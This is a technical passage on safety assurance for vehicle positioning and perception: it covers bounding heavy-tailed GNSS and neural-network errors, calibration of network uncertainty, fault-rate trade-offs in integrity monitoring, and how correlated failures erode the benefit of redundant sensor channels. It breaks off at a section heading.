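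On the road drive, the fused position was off by an average of 2.65 m east-west and 7.21 m north-south. The satellite-only position was off by 2.60 m and 6.99 m in the same directions. Both were more than 7 m from the true position but only about 0.2 m from each other, so no threshold on the difference between them could have revealed the error. The likely cause is a slowly changing error in the satellite ranges, such as an uncorrected delay in the upper atmosphere.

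This shared error also left no margin in a simpler bound that assumed independent, zero-mean errors. At one moment the bound was 9.97 m and the measured error was 10.00 m, a difference smaller than the uncertainty of the reference system. The full protection level was 10.43 m because it allows each satellite range a constant bias of up to 2 m. This allowance and the fault hypotheses together lowered availability from 93% to 88%.

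Slowly changing errors also reduce the amount of independent evidence. For the horizontal and vertical positions on the two drives, *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM* calculates only 9 to 44 effectively independent samples. With so few samples, the results cannot rule out failure rates as high as 7% to 32% at 95% confidence.

Two networks that compare different cameras with the same outdated map can produce the same wrong position. Testing also needs an independent reference, and *Beyond Dead Reckoning* calls for a trajectory that does not depend on the cameras, maps or learned features under test. If engineers use camera images to align a map and then judge a camera system against that map, a camera calibration error will affect both and will not appear in the results.

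## Error distributions and the uncertainties that networks report

Every protection level described so far starts from a standard deviation for each measurement. In satellite navigation, engineers derive it from long records of past errors. A camera network usually outputs its own for each measurement in each image. In both cases the calculation treats the errors as Gaussian out to five or six standard deviations, but real errors seldom follow a Gaussian that far.

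### How one distribution bounds another

A cumulative distribution function $F(x)$ gives the probability that the error is at most $x$. In 2000, DeCleene used such functions to define an overbound. In the notation of Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, the real distribution $F_e$ and the bounding distribution $F_{ob}$ are both centred on zero, and they have to satisfy

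$$F_{ob}(x) \ge F_e(x)\ \text{ where } F_e(x) \le \tfrac12, \qquad F_{ob}(x) \le F_e(x)\ \text{ where } F_e(x) > \tfrac12$$

The overbound assigns at least as much probability as the real distribution does to errors beyond any given distance from zero, on each side. If one error in a thousand lies more than 3 pixels to the right, the overbound must give such errors a probability of at least one in a thousand. For a Gaussian overbound, engineers look for the smallest standard deviation that meets this condition.

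Sometimes no Gaussian meets the overbounding condition everywhere, because a Gaussian tail falls so steeply that the real tail eventually rises above it. Maliet, Mimouni and colleagues (2025), in *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity*, explain that engineers therefore enforce the condition only down to probabilities slightly below the specified integrity risk. For a risk of 10⁻⁷, they still need either tens of millions of independent error samples or an assumption about the shape of the tail.

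### Why the bound has to survive addition

A position error is a weighted sum of measurement errors, and the weights change whenever a landmark appears or disappears. Engineers can study the errors of one type of measurement, but not every combination of errors that will occur on the road. So they need a rule ensuring that if each measurement error has an overbound, the same weighted sum of the overbounds will bound the position error.

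DeCleene proved this rule for independent errors, provided all the distributions are symmetric and unimodal (single-peaked). Gaussians are convenient here because the sum of independent Gaussian errors is also Gaussian.

The rule can fail badly when the error distribution is not symmetric. Suppose an error is zero half the time and otherwise follows the positive half of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. The full Gaussian overbounds this error. If the system averages 100 such errors, the rule gives a standard deviation of 0.1 pixels around zero. The real average stays close to 0.40 pixels, four of those standard deviations from zero, because errors that are never negative cannot cancel.

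Maliet and colleagues drop both conditions and multiply the protection level by a safety factor instead. At 5.5 standard deviations, the factor is 1.06 for five independent error sources, 1.22 for 20 and 1.74 for 100. For 30 keypoints, which give 60 pixel coordinates, it is 1.52. This moderate increase removes the need for two assumptions that are hard to verify, but the errors must still be independent and, in this basic version, unbiased.

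### Bias and paired overbounds

Rife, Pullen and colleagues (2006), in *Paired overbounding for nonideal LAAS and WAAS error distributions*, allow error distributions of any shape by using two bounds, one on each side:

$$F_L(x) \ge F_e(x) \ge F_R(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

In practice, both bounds are Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma_i$, centred at $-b_i$ and $+b_i$. The proof needs only independence. If the position estimate gives measurement $i$ the weight $s_i$, the margin for nominal error becomes

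$$\sum_i |s_i|\,b_i + k\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2\sigma_i^2}$$

Averaging more measurements shrinks the second term but not the first, so a possible offset of 0.05 m in each of the car's three sources added the full 0.05 m to its protection level.

Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?* presents paired bounding as a response to the difficulty of proving that real errors meet DeCleene's conditions. But the right-hand bound needs a heavier right tail and a lighter left tail than the real errors, and a symmetric Gaussian can meet both requirements only if it is shifted far to the right. This shift makes the bias term much larger than any real bias.

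A two-step method that Blanch and others published in 2018 reduces this problem. It first bounds each side with a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of any convenient shape and then overbounds that distribution with a Gaussian. Maliet and colleagues note that the first step needs a complex optimisation.

### A rare source of large errors

Suppose that 99.9% of a network's errors in one pixel coordinate follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, and the other 0.1% follow one with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. An engineer who models all of them with the 1-pixel Gaussian would find little wrong in an ordinary test:

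| | 1-pixel Gaussian | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share within 1.96 pixels | 95.00% | 94.92% |
| Standard deviation | 1.00 pixel | 1.05 pixels |
| Share beyond 5 pixels | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Share beyond 30 pixels | practically zero | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

Errors beyond 5 pixels are about 1,000 times as frequent as under the 1-pixel Gaussian, although the coverage of the 95% interval has barely changed.

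A Gaussian that covers errors of 30 pixels must place 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ of its probability beyond them. That share lies beyond 4.69 standard deviations, so the standard deviation must be 30/4.69, or about 6.4 pixels. The protection level grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so a bound of 26 m in the runway simulation would become about 166 m. The car's stricter nominal budget of 5 × 10⁻⁸ requires coverage out to 41 pixels and a standard deviation of 7.4 pixels.

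### Bounds that are not Gaussian

Much of this increase is unnecessary. If a system averages 30 independent errors of this kind, usually none come from the wide component, and almost never do more than two. Calculating directly from the two-component distribution gives a bound of about 2.0 pixels for the average at a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸. The 7.4-pixel Gaussian gives a bound of 7.4 pixels because it treats all 30 errors as if they came from a wide distribution. If every error followed the 1-pixel Gaussian, the bound would be 1.0 pixel.

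The same problem is even worse for satellites. *Jackknife ARAIM* models its measurements with three years of clock and orbit errors. For the Galileo satellite GSAT0206, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.28 m, but the largest was about 26 m, and the smallest valid Gaussian overbound had a standard deviation of 5.3 m. The overbound's standard deviation averaged 5.58 m across Galileo satellites, while Joerger and Pervan's earlier simulation had assumed 0.96 m.

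*Jackknife ARAIM* replaces this Gaussian with the Principal Gaussian overbound, which is built from two Gaussians fitted to the recorded errors. Near zero it uses the narrow one plus a small constant, and beyond a changeover point it uses an enlarged version of the wide one. The overbound remains valid when errors are added together. *Jackknife ARAIM* compares both overbounds in a worldwide simulation of aircraft approaches with a vertical alert limit of 35 m. With Gaussian overbounds, adding Galileo to GPS increased the protection levels, and the position was unavailable 46% of the time. With the Principal Gaussian overbound, the system operated normally more than 92% of the time.

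The same mathematics would apply to pixel errors, but the calculation is slow. With two satellite systems, it took a median of 60 seconds per position on a laptop. In that time, a car at 130 km/h travels more than 2 km. A version for road use would need a much faster approximation that is still conservative.

Li and colleagues combine a Gaussian with a Cauchy distribution, which has a sharp peak and very heavy tails. The Cauchy fits closely around the many small errors, and the Gaussian bounds the tails. They prove that this bound also holds when errors are added together. It reduced the average vertical protection level by 15% compared with a single Gaussian for simulated symmetric errors, and by 47% compared with the two-step method for real asymmetric errors. They also point out that the Principal Gaussian overbound assumes a mean error of zero, which is often untrue of real measurements.

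All these methods start from a large record of errors, and they bound future errors only if those follow the same distribution. The car's location has little effect on a satellite's clock, but it can change the distribution of a network's errors from one junction to the next.

### Where a network's uncertainty comes from

A network can output a variance along with each measurement, as the runway network of Valentin and colleagues does. This variance is a learned prediction of the squared error, and it can be wrong, just as the predicted corner position can. The runway network does not compute its variances from the score map that gives the corner position, so they do not necessarily grow when that map has two competing peaks.

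Another method is to train several networks and compare their answers. If $M$ networks in such an ensemble output means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, the combined variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The second term measures disagreement. Dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network by switching off randomly chosen units and repeating the calculation. A further option is to disturb the input slightly and query the network again, which is what Gupta and Gao did with their 24 displaced poses.

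*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the company Daedalean, distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Its main example is a camera system that detects other aircraft. Aleatory uncertainty comes from limits of the measurement itself, such as when a distant helicopter covers one pixel of a 12-megapixel image. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A predicted variance mainly describes aleatory uncertainty. Disagreement in an ensemble can indicate both, because separately trained networks often respond differently to unfamiliar images.

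Agreement between networks is weaker evidence, because five networks trained on the same images may all follow the same tar seam instead of the lane line. The second term of the formula is then close to zero even though all five are wrong. Adding more networks would not help if they make the same mistake.

### What a calibration curve tests

To draw a calibration curve, engineers take many images with known true coordinates. For each probability $\rho$ between 0 and 1, they use the network's predicted distribution for each coordinate to calculate the value below which the true coordinate should fall with probability $\rho$. They then plot the share of true coordinates that fall below their calculated values against $\rho$. If the network is perfectly calibrated, the curve is the diagonal.

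For a classifier, the equivalent check is whether 70% of the objects it scores at 0.7 belong to the predicted class. Cima and colleagues cite a 2005 study that found neural networks well calibrated and a 2017 study that found modern ones were not. Scores that add up to one therefore cannot be assumed to be accurate probabilities.

Rare errors barely change the curve. In the two-component example, it departs from the diagonal by at most 0.04 percentage points, far less than the width of a plotted line. Counting large errors is a much more sensitive test. The 1,261 runway validation images contain 10,088 corner coordinates. If their errors followed the two-component distribution, about six would be off by more than 5 pixels, compared with an expected 0.006 under the 1-pixel Gaussian. Published calibration results would be more useful for safety if they included such counts.

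The curve also averages over all the test images. Suppose 99% of the images were taken by day, where the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels, and 1% on wet roads at night, where the standard deviation is 2 pixels. If the network always outputs an interval of ±1.0 pixel, that interval contains 95% of the errors overall. It contains less than 40% of the errors on wet roads at night, and a car may drive in those conditions for hours.

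A network that always predicts the same wide distribution can be calibrated without being useful. Valentin and colleagues therefore also measure sharpness, which for their Gaussians is the predicted standard deviation. Small standard deviations are desirable only if the calibration holds, ideally in each condition separately.

### How network errors depart from the Gaussian model

Valentin and colleagues justify their Gaussian model with the central limit theorem. They argue that keypoint errors come from many independent causes, such as camera noise, lighting and limited image resolution, and that the sum of many such effects tends towards a Gaussian. This is reasonable for small errors, but it does not cover an error with one dominant cause, such as a misidentified line. The theorem is also least accurate in the far tail, where a protection level depends on it most. Their experiments show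 good calibration, but this cannot establish that the far tail is Gaussian, for the reason just given. The satellite data show that heavy tails are possible even in a carefully maintained system whose ordinary errors are a few decimetres.

Misidentification can also give the distribution several peaks. If a network sometimes follows a tar seam half a metre from the lane line, its errors cluster around zero and around half a metre. A network that averages over a score map can also produce errors between these clusters. With 60% of the score on the line and 40% on the seam, the average lies 0.20 m from the line, where there is neither. A standard deviation that reflects the spread between the two positions would be about 0.24 m, which makes the protection level very large but safe. Keeping both positions as separate hypotheses would be better, because another sensor could then rule one of them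 out.

Bias that depends on the scene disappears from an overall average. A network might place lane lines 3 cm too far left when shadows fall from one side and 3 cm too far right when they fall from the other. Its mean error over the year would be zero, but every estimate on one morning drive would have the same offset. This effect occurs at least in satellite positioning, where both estimates on the Hong Kong road drive were off by an average of about 7 m to one side. Cima and colleagues point out that guarantees about a network's average error allow such systematic errors in parts of its operating range, whereas filters that combine measurements over time assume that errors have a mean of zero. They recommend correcting the training data or, where that is impossible, identifying the affected conditions and treating them separately. A paired overbound can cover the remaining bias if the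 largest bias in any scene is known.

The size of the noise also changes with the input, but this alone does not invalidate a protection level, because networks predict a new variance for each image. Engineers can divide every test error by its predicted standard deviation and look for an overbound of the ratios. If that overbound has a standard deviation of 1.5, the system multiplies every predicted standard deviation by 1.5. However, the same factor has to hold in every condition. The scale that Klushyn and colleagues fitted to flight data suited the pixel errors overall but not the failures in fog.

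### Unfamiliar conditions

The most dangerous departure is a large error with a small stated uncertainty, as in the fog example. Training adjusts the variance output only for inputs that resemble the training images. For other inputs, the network extrapolates, and nothing ensures that the variance will be large. Valentin and colleagues warn that their model may be highly confident and severely wrong on such inputs, so they added the residual test. Cima and colleagues likewise consider a predicted uncertainty meaningful only for data similar to the training data.

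Even a small change in conditions can make the bounds fail too often. On one more drive around the city where Gupta and Gao's training images came from, lateral and longitudinal bounds based only on the network's stated uncertainty failed five times as often as permitted. A different country, a new camera or snow would presumably be a larger change.

One defence is to check whether an image resembles the training data before relying on the uncertainty the network reports. Cima and colleagues suggest checking simple quantities such as brightness, contrast and the amount of texture, calculated for all or part of the image. More general checks must first compress the image into a few numbers, because a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. They can do this with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them.

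Such a check can show that an image is unfamiliar, but an image that passes may still be unfamiliar, because the compression may have discarded the difference. Correcting the image can also hide the problem. If software brightens a dark image to the usual level, the image passes the brightness check even though the detail lost in the dark is still missing. In an automated taxiing system that Cima and colleagues describe, an autoencoder could stop the aircraft when the images looked unfamiliar, but the system's designers did not count it as a trusted component. A car could also use an autoencoder as an additional trigger for slowing down, without its designers claiming credit for it in the integrity budget.

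### Stated variances that are too small or too large

The consequences of a wrong variance depend on whether it is too large or too small. In the following table, each of the car's three sources has a true standard deviation of 0.10 m. The false-alarm rate should be one in 100,000, and noise should exceed its share of the slope-formula protection level once in 20 million estimates.

| Stated standard deviation | False alarms | Noise exceeds its margin | Protection level |
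|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 1 in 18 | 1 in 160 | 0.31 m |
| 0.083 m | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 180,000 | 0.52 m |
| **0.10 m** | **1 in 100,000** | **1 in 20 million** | **0.63 m** |
| 0.20 m | practically never | practically never | 1.26 m |

Understating the standard deviations makes ordinary noise look like a fault, so false alarms become frequent. It also makes the protection level too small, which is the dangerous effect. In the second row, an error of only a sixth makes noise exceed its margin more than 100 times as often as intended. The smaller protection level also raises availability, which makes the system look better.

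Overstating the uncertainties makes the residual test less sensitive. With a stated uncertainty of 0.20 m, a camera error of 0.90 m passes the test about 98% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the stated value is right. The protection level also doubles, so it still covers the resulting position error of 0.30 m, and the system is safe but seldom available.

A single overconfident source does disproportionate damage, because least squares gives more weight to measurements with small stated variances. If only the camera's stated standard deviation is too small, at 0.03 m instead of 0.10 m, the camera receives 85% of the weight. The combined estimate then has a stated standard deviation of 0.028 m and a true one of 0.085 m. Noise exceeds its margin about once in 13 estimates, but the alarm sounds only about once in 300, because the estimate stays close to the camera's measurement and leaves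 little of the camera's error in the residual. A lower limit on every stated variance is a simple protection against this.

### Integrity and credibility

Yan and colleagues use "credibility" to mean whether the evidence and the model behind a stated uncertainty justify it. Integrity concerns whether the risk of using a dangerously wrong position without a warning is low enough for a particular operation. If a network's 95% intervals contain 95% of the errors in every road condition, those intervals are credible. This does not show that the network meets an integrity requirement of 10⁻⁷, which concerns much rarer errors.

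The distinction also matters after an accident. If a position error exceeds the alert limit without a warning, the cause may be an omitted fault, an unjustified fault rate, or the residual risk included in a correct model. Yan and colleagues conclude that such an event should be investigated but does not by itself prove that the risk exceeds the requirement. With a risk budget of 10⁻⁷ per estimate, though, an event in the first few thousand estimates would be strong evidence against the model.

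They attribute statements that are not credible to either misused evidence, such as test data that omit relevant conditions, or inadequate models. An inadequate model may have the wrong amount of noise or the wrong structure. Scaling the variances can correct the amount of noise, but it does not remove a bias or account for a missing type of fault.

A common diagnostic shows how easily the two are confused. When the true position is known, engineers can divide the squared error by the stated variance, which should give 1 on average for a single coordinate. In the two-component example, the average is 1.10. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1.05 pixels would bring it to about 1, but errors beyond 5 pixels would still be more than 300 times as frequent as the corrected Gaussian implies. When the true position is unknown, engineers can compare new measurements with the system's predictions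 of them. This check works while driving, but it cannot reveal an error that the measurements and predictions share.

### Counting gross errors as faults

One can defend the Gaussian model by treating 30-pixel errors as faults, which RAIM already handles separately from nominal errors. The nominal standard deviation can then stay near 1 pixel, and the residual test deals with the faults. RAIM's bound holds for faults of any size, so the size of the gross errors doesn't need to be known. This is a considerable advantage for networks, whose worst errors may be hundreds of pixels.

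The reply is right, but it exchanges one unknown for another. The system now needs the rate of gross errors, and the choice of boundary determines how low that rate is. For the two-component distribution, the exchange looks like this:

| Errors counted as faults | Fault rate per coordinate | Standard deviation of the nominal overbound |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond 5 pixels | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 pixels |
| Beyond 16 pixels | 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 pixels |
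| Beyond 26 pixels | 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 pixels |
| None | – | 7.4 pixels |

The last row is for the nominal budget of 5 × 10⁻⁸. According to *Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation*, Advanced RAIM uses nominal models that are valid 99.999% of the time, which corresponds to the third row. To match that figure, a network with these errors would need a nominal standard deviation more than five times that of its ordinary errors.

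The first row gives much smaller nominal errors, but its faults are frequent enough to coincide. A keypoint has two coordinates, so about one keypoint in 800 is faulty. With four independent keypoints, two are faulty in about nine images per million, which uses up most of the 10⁻⁵ budget from the runway simulation. With five keypoints, double faults exceed the budget, so the monitor has to include pairs of faults in its list.

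For learned components, the first row is still the better choice if there are enough measurements to handle pairs. A few thousand test images are enough to estimate a rate near one in a thousand, but not the shape of a tail at 10⁻⁷. However, the rate has to hold in each condition. If one estimate in 20 is faulty in heavy rain and one in 2,000 otherwise, and it rains heavily 1% of the time, the average is one in 1,000. A protection level based on that average is too small during heavy rain, unless the car detects the rain and uses a separate fault rate for it.

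## Whether redundant channels fail independently

A car can obtain the same information through two separate channels, such as one that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. A channel consists of one or more sensors and all the software that turns their data into a usable output. If one channel misses a pedestrian, the other may still detect them. The added safety depends on how often both channels miss the same pedestrian, which cannot be calculated from their separate failure rates alone.

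### The argument for multiplying

If each channel misses one object in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same object once in 100 million. To demonstrate that rate directly with 95% confidence, engineers would need to test 300 million objects without a joint miss. If they can assume independence, they can instead test each channel separately on about 37,000 objects.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, apply this argument to a complete sensing system. They want engineers to be able to repeat the tests on recorded drives after every major update, which is practical only if the test set stays small. They therefore propose that three subsystems decide by majority vote. The majority misses a real object, or reports one that does not exist, only if at least two subsystems make the same mistake at the same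 time.

They do not require exact independence. For the failures $F_1$ and $F_2$ of any two subsystems, they require only that

$$P(F_1 \text{ and } F_2) \le c\,P(F_1)\,P(F_2)$$

for some modest constant $c$. They call this one-sided approximate independence, because failures that coincide less often than chance do no harm. Three subsystems form three pairs, so if each fails with probability $p$, the majority fails with a probability of at most $3cp^2$. For a target of 10⁻⁹, they conclude that a test set on the order of 10⁵ examples is enough, instead of 10⁹.

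This condition is stricter than the word "approximate" suggests. With $p = 10^{-5}$, the target allows $c$ to be at most 3.3, so when one subsystem fails, a given other one may fail with it in at most one case in 30,000. This permitted share is $cp$, so the condition becomes stricter as the subsystems improve.

There are physical reasons to expect such low values. Bad weather affects cameras more than radar, while metal objects can cause errors in radar but not in cameras. Fog and heavy rain impair both cameras and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report false ones because of reflections from particles in the air. These differences are good reasons to expect less overlap than between two cameras, but they do not show that the overlap is below one in 30,000. Dense fog can also make a lidar miss a real object.

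Mobileye, the driver-assistance company that Shashua co-founded, has used the argument under the name True Redundancy. One subsystem is meant to drive with cameras alone and the other with radar and lidar alone, so that the company can validate each separately. In 2024, Mobileye described a scheme called Primary-Guardian-Fallback for outputs such as the course of a lane, where three answers can all differ and leave no majority. The guardian checks the primary answer, and if it rejects that answer, the car uses the fallback's. A wrong result still takes at least two failures, so the scheme needs the same independence condition.

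### What a small correlation costs

Let each channel have an indicator that equals 1 when the channel fails and 0 otherwise, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two indicators. If both channels fail with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

For rare failures, $\rho$ is almost the same as the probability that the second channel misses an object that the first has already missed. A correlation of 0.01 means that this happens about once in a hundred misses. For two channels that each miss one object in 10,000, the formula gives:

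| Correlation | Both channels miss | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 50 million | 5,000 times |
| **0.01** | **1 in 990,000** | **99 times** |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1 in 20,000 | 2 times |

At a correlation of 0.01, joint misses are about 100 times as frequent as under independence. Making each channel ten times as reliable would then reduce joint misses only tenfold instead of a hundredfold, because the second term of the formula dominates.

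RAIM depends on the same numbers when it assigns probabilities to simultaneous faults. In the three-source example of a camera, a lidar and a satellite receiver, each source is faulty in one estimate out of 100,000. If one in a hundred of those faults has a cause that affects all three sources, all three are faulty together in a fraction 10⁻⁷ of the estimates, which uses up the whole integrity budget. Adding fault hypotheses does not help, because no fault-free source is left to check the others against.

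A common cause is much less damaging if it leaves one source unaffected and the monitor allows for it. If an outdated map affects the camera and the lidar but not the satellite receiver, engineers can add "camera and lidar both wrong" as a single hypothesis with a prior of 10⁻⁷. With solution separation, the protection level then rises only from 0.38 m to 0.40 m. If the shared cause accounts for a tenth of the faults in both sources, the protection level rises to 0.51 m. A monitor that assumed independence would report 0.38 m in both cases.

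### Lessons from independently written software

Aerospace engineers once hoped to make software reliable by giving the same specification to several teams and letting their programs vote. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each version ran on one million random test cases. Twenty-three versions succeeded in more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent.

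Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained how this can happen without any contact between the teams, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. They assign each input $x$ a difficulty $\theta(x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Two versions may be fully independent on any given input. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is nevertheless

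$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta), \qquad p = E[\theta]$$

It equals $p^2$ only if every input is equally difficult.

This describes neural networks fairly well, since retraining a network from different random starting values amounts to drawing another version. Suppose one object in 1,000 is a pedestrian largely hidden behind parked cars, and each network misses 10% of such pedestrians but detects everything else. Each network then misses one object in 10,000. Both networks miss the same object in one case in 100,000, which is 1,000 times the rate obtained by multiplying their individual miss rates. The correlation between their misses is 0.1, although the networks share no code, training images or random numbers.

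Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to versions developed by different methods, in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The theoretical case for using different sensors is that the covariance can be zero or negative. For example, a camera might miss one in 1,000 objects in low sun and none otherwise, while a radar misses one in 1,000 near metal barriers and none elsewhere. Suppose 10% of all objects are in low sun and 10% are near barriers. If the two conditions are unrelated, multiplying the sensors' overall miss rates gives exactly the joint miss rate. If the conditions never coincide, there are no joint misses, and if they always coincide, joint misses are ten times as frequent as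 the product. The joint miss rate therefore depends on the roads and the time of day as well as on the sensors.

### What learned channels have in common

A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause makes several supposedly redundant channels fail together. The following causes can affect learned channels:

| Cause | Two networks using one camera | Camera channel and radar-lidar channel |
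|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the lens, or glare | Both | Camera only |
| Heavy rain, fog or snow | Both | Often both, to different degrees |
| Object absent from the training drives | Both, if they share training data | Both, if one fleet recorded all the data |
| Systematically wrong labels | Both, if they share labels | Both, if the labels have one origin |
| Object hidden by a parked truck | Both | Usually both |
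| Outdated map | Both, if they use it | Both, if they use it |
| Wrong mounting angles or clock offset | Both | Both, if they share a calibration or a clock |

Labeling errors can cause camera and lidar networks to miss the same objects. This is easy to overlook because the labels are not part of the finished car. Annotators may use camera images to help them draw boxes in lidar data. If they fail to notice an object in the image, it goes unmarked in both training sets, and both networks learn to treat similar objects as background. The same can happen if one large network labels the data for both channels. Testers who rely on those labels will not discover the problem.

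A shared architecture links the failures of two channels less strongly than it may seem to. Two networks of the same type may process unusual textures in similar ways, but replacing one with a different type would not change any row of the table. A single network that combines camera, lidar and radar data counts as one channel despite its several sensors, because it has only one output, so engineers can only test it as a whole.

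### Correlations between trained networks

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured how strongly the errors of different networks coincide. They used small networks that classify tiny pictures of handwritten letters (EMNIST) or of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10). For each pair of networks, they varied the training images, the architecture and the method of setting the starting weights, and repeated every combination ten times.

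With the same training images, the errors had a correlation of 0.71 on letters and 0.73 to 0.74 on the other pictures. Changing the architecture or starting weights barely affected the correlation. Using separate training images had the largest effect, lowering it to about 0.58 and 0.65.

This reduction did not make the pairs any safer. The networks trained on separate images were also less accurate, although according to the paper each network received half of the available training images in either case. Inserting the correlations and error rates into the formula shows how often both networks were wrong:

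| Pictures | Training images | Error rate of one network | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Same | 8.8% | 0.71 | 6.5% |
| Letters | Separate | 10.4% | 0.58 | 6.5% |
| Animals and vehicles | Same | 27.7% | 0.73 | 22% |
| Animals and vehicles | Separate | 33.9% | 0.66 | 26% |

The joint error rate stayed the same on letters and rose on the other pictures, so a lower correlation does not prove that a system is safer. Safety depends on how often both channels fail together, and making each channel worse in its own way can lower the correlation without reducing that rate.

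Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the test pictures into eight equal groups by how certain the two networks were. In the least certain group, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.45. In the most certain groups it was close to 1, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other was almost always wrong too. Neither disagreement between the networks nor high stated uncertainty would alert a safety monitor to such an error. Part of the effect may come from mislabelled test pictures, since two networks that both recognise a letter correctly would both count as wrong if its label were wrong. The experiment does not distinguish these cases from real shared errors.

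A joint error in this study means that both networks gave a wrong answer, though not necessarily the same one. If one network reads a "q" as a "g" and the other reads it as a "y", comparing their outputs still reveals an error. For classification, the correlations therefore overstate the share of errors that a comparison would miss. But if both channels miss a pedestrian and report an empty road, their outputs agree, and a comparison does not reveal the error.

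### Training networks to disagree

Training can also make networks fail on different pictures. Gottschalk and colleagues trained two networks together and penalized each for giving weight to the other's wrong answer. A very large penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and made the networks' combined answer almost one percentage point more accurate than the original 93.5%.

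Training five networks to differ brought a similarly small benefit. After ordinary training, at least one of the five was right on 96% of the letters, whereas the figure would have been nearly 100% if their errors had been independent. Training them to differ raised it to 97% at best. A stronger penalty reduced the mean correlation to 0.43, but mostly by making some of the networks much less accurate, including one that was right on only 39% of the letters.

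Giving each network a different view of an object had a much larger effect. In another experiment, each network received flat images of three-dimensional models of handwritten digits, seen from one of five fixed angles. With ordinary training, the mean correlation was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that all received the same images of letters. Penalizing shared errors then brought no useful further improvement. For 97% of the digits, at least one network was right, although the average network was right on 75%.

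The five views imitate separate sensors only loosely. They all show the same object with the same kind of signal, so real cameras and radars might fail together less often. But the toy digits don't include wet objects, objects hidden behind others or objects absent from the training data, all of which could make real sensors fail together.

The error rates are also much higher than those of a car's perception system. When each network is wrong 25% of the time, a correlation of 0.24 makes two of them fail together only 1.7 times as often as independence predicts. If the same correlation applied to two channels that each miss one object in 10,000, joint misses would be about 2,400 times as frequent as predicted. These experiments don't show whether the correlation would stay that high at lower error rates. Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning implies that this depends on whether the remaining errors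 are scattered or concentrated on a few hard scenes. Concentration seems more likely because developers remove the easy errors first.

### How much data a low correlation takes to prove

Gottschalk and colleagues estimate how many labelled images it would take to show that a car's perception is safe enough. The total depends on assumptions such as how much safer than a human driver the car has to be, and their lowest figure for a single system is 1.5 trillion. Redundancy changes that figure as follows:

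| System | Labelled images, lowest estimate |
|---|---|
| One channel | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| Two independent channels | 5.2 × 10⁷ |
| Three independent channels | 2.1 × 10⁶ |
| Two channels, correlation 0.01 | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Three channels, correlations of 0.01 | 6.1 × 10⁹ |

The two figures for three channels follow from the paper's formulas but differ slightly from its printed values of 1.5 million and 5.0 billion. In those cases, the paper does not consistently apply its correction for testing several channels.

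A correlation of only 0.01 between two channels makes the test about 700 times as large as it would be if they were independent. Adding a third channel reduces the test by a factor of six, but it still requires six billion labelled images. The paper notes that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature. With the lowest correlation it measured, redundancy would cut the amount of data by a factor of ten at most.

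Even these figures assume that the engineers already know the correlation. To benefit fully from two channels with a failure rate of $p$ each, they have to show that $\rho$ is no larger than about $p$. An estimated correlation has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ observations if the true value is zero. The test therefore needs roughly

$$N \approx \frac{z^2}{p^2}$$

observations, where $z^2$ is about 2.7 for 95% confidence. For $p = 10^{-4}$, this is 270 million objects. Testing the joint failure rate directly takes 300 million, so the proof of independence costs almost as much as the test it was supposed to replace.

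The normal approximation behind this formula is crude when only a few joint failures are expected, but simple counting leads to the same conclusion. Engineers could collect objects that the first channel missed and count how many the second also missed. If the second channel detected all of the first 300, they could claim with 95% confidence that it shares less than 1% of the first channel's misses. If the first channel misses one object in 10,000, collecting 300 misses takes about three million objects. The result supports a joint miss rate of one in a million, which is useful but a hundred times higher than the product of the two channels' miss rates. To claim the full product, engineers would need 30,000 misses by the first channel with none shared by the second, which again requires 300 million objects.

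### Estimating reliability without the truth

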